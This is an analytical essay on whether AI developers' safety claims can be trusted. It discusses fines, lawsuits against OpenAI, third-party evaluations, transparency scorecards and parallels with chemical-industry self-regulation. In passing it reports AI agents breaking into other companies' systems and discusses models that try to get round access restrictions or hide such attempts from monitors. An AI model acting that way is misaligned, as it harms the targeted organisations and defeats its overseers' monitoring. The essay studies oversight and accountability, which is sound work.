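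A claim such as "the risk is low" is an opinion, which is harder to punish than a false statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that called a risk "low" after its own staff had calculated otherwise could therefore be liable, but it would be harder to hold a company liable if it had made no calculation.

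SB 53 also does little to ensure that anyone inspects developers. It does not require outside audits, but developers must describe how they use third parties, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the idea behind the law is for companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and for public bodies to have the power to check it. The report considers the law a critical first step, but says California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

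### How much a capped fine deters

If fines are capped at $1 million and a false claim has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine deters only false claims worth less than $500,000 to the company. If being believed is worth $10 million, a company that is sure to be fined still comes out $9 million ahead. More inspectors can't fix this, because they can make a fine more likely but can't raise it above the cap.

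The next table gives the largest gain from a false claim that each loss would deter. The first two rows use the American state caps for one violation. The third uses 3% of an imaginary company's $20 billion annual turnover. The last row assumes that the same company is worth $1 trillion, that its shares fall by 5% when the truth comes out, and that investors who can sue hold a tenth of the shares.

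| Loss if caught | 10% chance of paying | 50% chance | Certain to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| $600 million | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

The imaginary company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The state fines are trivial compared with what a reputation for safety could bring it in sales or lighter regulation, but the EU's maximum fine is not. The state caps apply per violation, so a court might count one false claim in ten documents as ten violations. Even then, a 50% chance of paying $10 million in total would deter only false claims that gain the company less than $5 million.

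The investors' row is the least certain because it depends on shareholders caring whether the claim was true. A false claim about catastrophic risk might not move the share price when the truth comes out, leaving investors with no loss to recover. Securities law therefore protects better against false claims about things that affect profits, such as a product's reliability, than against false claims about dangers that fall mostly on the public. Still, a stock market listing like the one Anthropic has been preparing would give many more people a reason to sue over a company's false statements.

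A small fine may still matter if it comes with worse consequences. If a court found that a company had misled the public about catastrophic risk, the company could lose government contracts and talented staff, and lawyers would quote the finding in other cases. The publicity would then be the main penalty, and the fine would matter mainly as confirmation that the accusation was true.

### Eight states against OpenAI

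Older laws may cost developers more than the new ones. In October 2026 at least eight states, including Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

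According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. They also cite the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and say the dangers were foreseeable.

These are allegations, and the reports mention no ruling on any of them. OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the break-in discovered in July. Fortune says all the incidents in the suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is not at all clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

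Penalties under consumer laws could be far larger than under SB 53, because these laws often set a modest fine for each violation and a popular product can produce a great many violations. Arizona's statute, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Courts have discretion over both the counting and the amount, so the actual penalty could be much lower. Levy reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over social media and children, which ended a trial and settled claims by nearly every state.

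The suits are an imprecise test of safety claims, though, because they combine what OpenAI said about its testing with what ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. If OpenAI paid a large settlement, other companies might conclude that harming users is expensive, but not that misdescribing their tests is. A settlement would also not establish whether the claim about testing was false. The penalty would make such claims more believable only if a court decided what "adequate" testing is and whether OpenAI had done it.

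The suits could also lead lawyers to advise companies to say less about their safety testing, since a company that never describes its testing can't mislead anyone about it. The new laws partly prevent this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, but leave them plenty of freedom to be vague.

### What happens after an evaluator finds a problem

Most findings about AI models never reach a court, so it matters whether companies respond to them anyway. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

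The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding.

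They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

This is strong evidence that the public seldom sees a consequence, but much weaker evidence that companies do nothing. A company might fix a problem without announcing it, to avoid showing attackers where to look or admitting a fault to future plaintiffs. It might announce the fix but not credit the evaluator, perhaps because its own staff had found the same problem. It might also have withdrawn the model before the report came out, or had good reasons to think the finding was wrong.

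The 25 documented responses don't show how many problems companies fixed without public credit. If companies publicly credit evaluators for half of the problems they fix, they fixed about 50 of the 179, or 28%. If they do so for one in five, they fixed about 125, or 70%. Casper and colleagues can't tell which case is closer to the truth, so they conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify.

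The definition is also stricter than the everyday meaning of "response". If Anthropic corrected the miscounted survey answer that METR found in the February report, readers would benefit, but the correction presumably wouldn't qualify because it isn't a mitigation. Yet the study would apparently count a company's announcement of a specific new safeguard even if the safeguard didn't work.

However, a secret repair does almost nothing to help someone decide whether to believe a safety claim. Penalties make claims credible only if readers can see that companies with bad results suffer for them or have to fix them. There was only one binding action among the 211 findings, which suggests that until August 2026 companies had little to fear from governments after a bad evaluation. This is partly because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the Commission could not fine model providers until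 August. Many of the findings also concerned dangerous behaviour rather than false statements, so they are weak evidence of how often companies get away with false claims.

Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A modest start would be to require a developer to state within, say, 60 days whether it accepts a finding and what it has done about it. Readers could then tell a quiet repair from a refusal, and a false reply could itself bring a penalty.

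Losing trust could help punish developers for false claims without any law, but it has been unreliable. OpenAI's underfunding of its Superalignment team did the company little visible harm until insiders talked. A company can also lose trust because it allowed an inspection. Anthropic let METR investigate, which led to headlines about redactions and an understated claim, while a developer that allowed no investigation gave journalists no similar findings to report. Careful readers allow for this. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for permitting the investigation even though the results alarmed him. If most customers and officials notice only the criticism, companies will have another reason to keep inspectors out.

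### Claims too vague to be false

Inspections and fines may be premature if developers' claims are too vague to check, as Cotra argues. In Cotra's view, no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a test of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on such tests.

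Cotra therefore wants third parties to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing evidence, as scientists do. These third parties would form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Rival companies could then copy precautions that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the companies. Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in as an example. METR published its methods for that investigation, but not its prompts or code.

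METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how hard this is to achieve. It produced new evidence of the kind Cotra asks for, but most of the best evidence stayed secret. Until that changes, outside scientists can't judge the acceleration for themselves and have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic, though METR at least doesn't sell the model.

The objection is strongest against overall ratings. Nobody could prove that a risk was "low" rather than "very low" in July, so a fine for giving the wrong rating would be arbitrary. The objection is weaker against narrower statements, which others can check. METR could recalculate "not yet by a factor of 2" because it contained a number, and the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered could check the dates and details in Anthropic's disclosure. Penalties could begin with claims like these while the science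 needed to assess broader claims develops.

A precise claim names a system and a period, gives a quantity, and specifies who could check it and how. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Vague claim | Precise version | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Our internal agents are low-risk | In October, agents tried to get round an access restriction in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions | A random sample of October's sessions, chosen and read by an evaluator |
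| We monitor our models closely | Monitors checked every session within 24 hours and caught at least 90% of 200 attacks that outsiders had planted | Time-stamped logs and a new set of planted attacks |
| AI is speeding up our research | On 15 July our central estimate was 1.9 times, and we saw a 40% chance that it was above 2 | The internal estimate, as written down on that date |

An evaluator could test the first of these with ordinary statistics. If agents misbehaved in 1 session in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain no cases only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean sample would be good evidence for the claim. If the evaluator found ten cases, the claim would almost certainly be false, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce ten or more only about 0.1% of the time.

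By the same arithmetic, the evaluator would need about three million clean sessions to support a claim of fewer than 1 in a million, and one exception could be the catastrophe. The evaluator also has to recognise an attempt, which is difficult if the model hides it. Even a true claim about October is weak evidence about a more capable model in December. Precise claims can establish that a company's precautions worked as described over a certain period, but it still takes judgement to conclude from this that the risk of catastrophe is low, and Cotra worries about that gap.

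Readers could also learn something from whether a developer makes a precise claim. A company that has counted its incidents loses little by publishing the number, but one that hasn't looked, or didn't like what it found, takes a risk if it publishes a reassuring figure that an evaluator can check. Developers currently have little reason to take that risk. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" led to a public correction, whereas METR would have had nothing to recalculate if a developer had written only "somewhat faster". As long as regulators and customers find vague phrases just as reassuring, a cautious lawyer will recommend them.

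## Whether developers that disclose more are safer

White and Umbers needed measurements of both colour and toxicity for each animal in their meta-analysis. Three studies from 2025 graded what AI companies publish, which is the counterpart of colour. None measured how safe the companies' models are, so the studies can't show on their own whether companies that disclose more are safer.

### Three scorecards for AI companies

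*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest scorecard of foundation models, the large AI models that companies adapt for many different products. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, such as training data and computing power. The rest concern the model itself, its release, and how people use it. A company can therefore earn points for disclosing facts that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as what it paid for licensed data.

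IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 but above the 37 of 2023. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025, but some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

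Wan and colleagues say that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put into their reports. Companies that prepared their own report for the index scored much higher than the six, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to gather themselves. The rankings are also unstable. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023, then last and second-last in 2025. This seems more likely to reflect changes in reporting habits and in the index than their models becoming less safe relative to the others.

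The second scorecard deals more directly with safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

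All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had written, and acknowledge that the companies may act differently. OpenAI, for example, gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised.

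A third group of researchers tried to grade companies' conduct. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

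Wang and colleagues accepted evidence only from the companies' own public documents, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work but published nothing about it. Companies averaged only 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and 11 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security and a good reason not to describe it. The rule can also inflate a company's score, because it excludes news reports. The 2024 reporting on OpenAI's neglected safety team, for example, could not lower OpenAI's score.

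| Scorecard | What the researchers graded | Companies | Lowest | Typical | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Information disclosed about the main model | 13 | 14 (Midjourney, xAI) | Mean 41 | 95 (IBM) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Written commitments in safety frameworks | 12 | 8% (Cohere) | Median 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping promises to the White House | 16 | 13% (Apple) | Mean 53% | 83% (OpenAI) |

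Each scorecard has a different company at the top. IBM, which had the index's highest-ever transparency score, was among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights. "Discloses more" can mean several things, just as measuring hue, brightness or contrast can give different results for the same ladybird. Anyone comparing disclosure with safety would have to choose one meaning before looking at the results.

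### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Chemical companies faced a similar problem of trust in the 1980s. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public blamed the whole industry. In October 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices.

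Like today's AI safety frameworks, the codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its factories or, in principle, by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress and did not need outside verification. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

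In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members were cleaner than non-members. They could measure this hidden quality because American law required factories above a certain size, members or not, to report their toxic emissions to the government. The study used reports from 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated how much more or less each factory emitted than expected for its size and type of product.

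Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than others in their line of business, or if their line of business was itself dirtier. The first tendency was statistically clear but weak, with a simple correlation between membership and relative emissions of only about 0.08. Membership was therefore a slightly unfavourable sign, but an outsider could learn very little from it about any particular company.

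Members also improved more slowly than non-members. They fell behind by about 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' relative emissions had a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself before and after joining or leaving, but this test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement is therefore shaky, and King and Lenox found no sign that it helped them improve faster.

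Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the public's attention to companies outside it. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

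If the result is right, Responsible Care failed the separating condition. Dirty companies had the most to gain from a respectable label because they were the most likely to face lawsuits and inspections, and they could join without becoming cleaner. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", since a shared code makes good and bad companies harder to tell apart. They contrast it with the nuclear industry's safety institute, which was backed by a regulator that could shut down plants, and propose that such programmes need penalties from "informed outsiders".

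The industry later added some outside checks. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry's reply to the research included a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. The results up to 1996 are therefore evidence about the original programme, which had no such checks, and may not apply to the later one.

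### Why studies of pollution and disclosure disagree

Accounting researchers have asked whether companies that publish more about the environment pollute less, which is even closer to the question about AI. Hummel and Schlick, in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, explain that voluntary disclosure theory predicts that clean companies will publish more, because they have good news and dirty companies can't safely imitate them, whereas legitimacy theory predicts that dirty companies will publish more, because they are under pressure to justify themselves.

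Both theories have support. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2002 study by Patten that compared the 1990 annual reports of 131 American companies with their toxic emissions in 1988. After allowing for size and industry, Patten found that companies with worse records wrote more about the environment. The relationship was stronger in industries that people don't usually think of as polluting.

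By contrast, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that among 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries, the cleaner companies disclosed more. However, some patterns in the data fitted legitimacy theory better.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted as disclosure. Clarkson and colleagues considered only information that companies were free to withhold, and graded it with a new index based on widely used reporting guidelines. Annual reports also contain facts that companies have to disclose, and a polluter may have more of these to report. *Do environmental disclosures in U.S. annual reports differ by environmental performance?* (2000) compared ten companies that *Fortune* had named as environmental leaders with ten it had named as laggards, and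 found that the laggards made significantly more mandatory disclosures. Similarly, an AI developer may publish a long account of incidents because it had more incidents that the law requires it to report.

This can't be the whole explanation, because similar methods have produced opposite results. Cho and colleagues describe a study that used Clarkson's method on 324 American electric utilities and found a positive relationship. Another study they describe applied the same framework to 74 American companies and found a negative relationship. In 2011, Clarkson and other colleagues also found a negative relationship among 51 Australian companies.

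How a study measures pollution could matter too. Delmas and Doctori Blass show in *Measuring corporate environmental performance* that companies' ratings change considerably depending on whether they are based on toxic releases and legal compliance or on environmental policies and disclosure. A study that used ratings based on policies and disclosure would partly be comparing disclosure with itself. The same could happen with AI if a safety rating included points for publishing a safety framework.

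The type of information a company discloses may reveal more than the amount. According to *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, a Rotman School of Management press release about Clarkson's study, companies that disclose because of bad publicity tend to give more "soft" information, which is hard to verify. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found that poor performers disclosed more information that matters little to a company's finances and less that matters a lot. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, describe firms that seem open because they report their relatively benign effects on the environment, while hiding their real record.

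These findings fit the separating condition fairly well. Dirty companies can publish good intentions as easily as clean ones but have more to lose by publishing their emissions. The amount of soft material should therefore be a poor guide to quality, or even a bad sign, and hard figures should be a better guide.

### What happens when researchers pool the results

Cho and colleagues combined 16 studies covering 2,672 companies and found an average association of 0.013 between disclosure and environmental performance. White and Umbers, who combined studies of animals, found an average of 0.34 between colour and toxicity on the same scale. The p-value of 0.796 reported for the company studies implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.11, so an average as high as 0.34 is very unlikely for companies.

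Although the average is near zero, the studies' results differed, and chance would not explain about 82% of the variation between them. A later check by Cho and colleagues contradicts this figure, attributing all of the variation to sampling error. Of the factors tested as explanations for the differences, only the decade of the data was significant. Country, type of industry, and the measures of disclosure and performance were not, but with 16 studies the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

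Later meta-analyses have reached conflicting results. Doan and Sassen (2020), in *The relationship between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, pooled 62 studies and found a weak negative relationship between performance and disclosure, with dirtier companies disclosing more. They also found that results varied with the measures researchers used. Ali, Wilson and Saeed (2024), in *A meta-analytical study of cultural conditions moderating the relationship between environmental performance*, pooled 43 studies and found a significant positive relationship. They caution that most of those studies did not account for the possibility that disclosure and performance influence each other.

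Whether companies that disclose more also pollute less seems to depend on the companies, disclosures and pollution measures included. Results for poison frogs are similarly contradictory from species to species, but the average result across the animal studies is at least clearly positive.

The relationship between disclosure and performance may also not be linear. Cho and colleagues report two studies, of 363 American and 533 Chinese companies, in which the best and worst performers both disclosed more than those in the middle. In such a case, the correlation could be close to zero even though disclosure and performance were strongly related. A reader still couldn't tell from a long report whether the company was unusually clean or unusually dirty.

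### How to test AI developers

A study of AI developers would need to measure safety independently of their disclosures. King and Lenox could do their research only because every large factory had to report the same chemicals in the same way, and they doubted that anyone could repeat the study in most other industries. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law requiring all developers to report incidents under one definition, together with outside tests that used the same methods on every company's models.

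With such data, a test might work like this:

1. Before the test period begins, graders score each developer's disclosures. They keep claims that an outsider could prove false separate from general statements of intent.
2. Evaluators who haven't seen the scores test the developers' current models for dangerous behaviour and try to get round their safeguards.
3. Over the following year, researchers record serious incidents, noting who discovered each one and how hard anybody had looked.
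4. They then calculate the correlation between disclosure and safety for each kind of claim, allowing for how capable the models are and how many people use them.

Whether a company disclosed information before or after an incident matters, because companies often publish more after something goes wrong. Cho and colleagues cite Patten's finding that other oil companies wrote more about the environment in their reports after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise published several long accounts of their security after the break-ins of 2026. A researcher who scored disclosures after the incidents might conclude that developers that disclose more are less safe, when the incidents had caused the extra disclosure.

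Comparisons of developers should account for how capable their models are, because a company whose models can't do much harm may look safe however little it discloses. Developers of the most powerful models may publish long risk reports because regulators demand them, and also have more incidents because their models can do more. Disclosure and safety would then be negatively correlated even if, among developers of equally capable models, those that disclosed more were safer.

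The argument about warning colours implies more than a positive correlation between disclosure and safety. If developers disclose honestly because faking is risky, claims that are risky to fake should track safety better than statements that anyone can make. If both kinds tracked it equally well, a simpler explanation would be that well-run companies write good documents and build safe models. Readers could still use the documents as a guide to safety, but not for the reason given in step 2 of the argument.

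Incident counts would be the weakest part of the test because they depend on how thoroughly each developer searches, so a developer that looks hard and reports what it finds could seem careless. King and Lenox had the same worry about factories that reported their emissions carefully. The 449 evaluation reports that Casper and colleagues collected could supply some outside evidence, but evaluators don't test every company equally often, so a raw count of bad findings would partly reflect how much testing each company received. Readers could learn little about catastrophes from any such study, since a developer can have a clean record for years while taking a small risk of an enormous accident.

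### Too few companies

Even with perfect measurements, the number of developers is a serious problem. Cho and colleagues give the standard error of a correlation on the Fisher scale as 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of independent cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

cases, where *z* is the correlation on that scale. For a correlation of 0.33, *z* is 0.343 and *n* comes to 70. There are nothing like 70 companies building the most advanced AI models.

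| Independent cases | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.65 | 24% |
| 30 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 70 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 200 | 0.20 | Over 99% |

The first row has as many cases as the transparency index has companies, and the second has as many as the White House study. If disclosure tracked safety as well as colour tracks toxicity, a study of 13 developers would probably miss the relationship. A study that did find a significant correlation would overstate its strength, because with 13 cases only an observed correlation of at least 0.55 counts as significant. One unusual company, such as IBM with its score of 95, could also change the result.

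Testing the more specific prediction would require even more developers. If checkable claims had a correlation of 0.33 with safety, general statements had none, and the two kinds of disclosure were uncorrelated, a study would need about 137 developers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if developers that published more of one kind also tended to publish more of the other.

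An obvious way to get more cases is to compare models instead of companies, since the largest developers release several a year, each with its own system card. But two models from one developer usually share training methods, safety staff and a house style for reports. Suppose 13 developers each release six models, giving 78 cases, and two models from the same developer correlate at 0.8 both in how much the developer discloses about them and in how safe they are. The 78 cases then carry about as much information as

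78 / (1 + 5 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 19

independent ones. With 19 cases, a study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more. If the correlation within a developer were 0.5 on both measures, the 78 models would be worth about 35 independent cases, which is better but still only half of what the study needs.

Developers aren't fully independent of one another, because they hire each other's staff, copy each other's documents and are subject to the same laws. Biologists who compare related species can correct for a similar problem with a family tree, but nobody has an equally useful one for AI companies' practices.

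Researchers could instead follow each developer over time and ask whether its models are safer when it discloses more about them. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as size or culture, as King and Lenox did when they compared companies with themselves. However, models also become more capable with each release, tests become harder, and new laws make reports longer. Two things that both rise over time will correlate even if they are unrelated. Even a long series of system cards from one company is also evidence about only that company.

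With so few developers, an experiment on individual claims might reveal more. Each developer would publish 12 precise safety claims about its coming work. A regulator would pick half of each developer's claims at random and announce that an evaluator will certainly check those six and may check the others. Later the evaluator would check all 12. If 20% of the unannounced claims were false but only 5% of the announced ones, about 73 claims of each kind would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the claims were independent. Thirteen developers would supply 78 of each kind. Because every developer would have claims in both groups, differences between developers would largely cancel out.

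This experiment would test whether the threat of inspection makes safety claims more accurate, which a correlation can't establish. It would work only if developers agreed to it and evaluators could recognise a false claim. Even if all 12 of a company's claims were true, that wouldn't show the company was safe, because the greatest danger might lie in something it had made no claim about.
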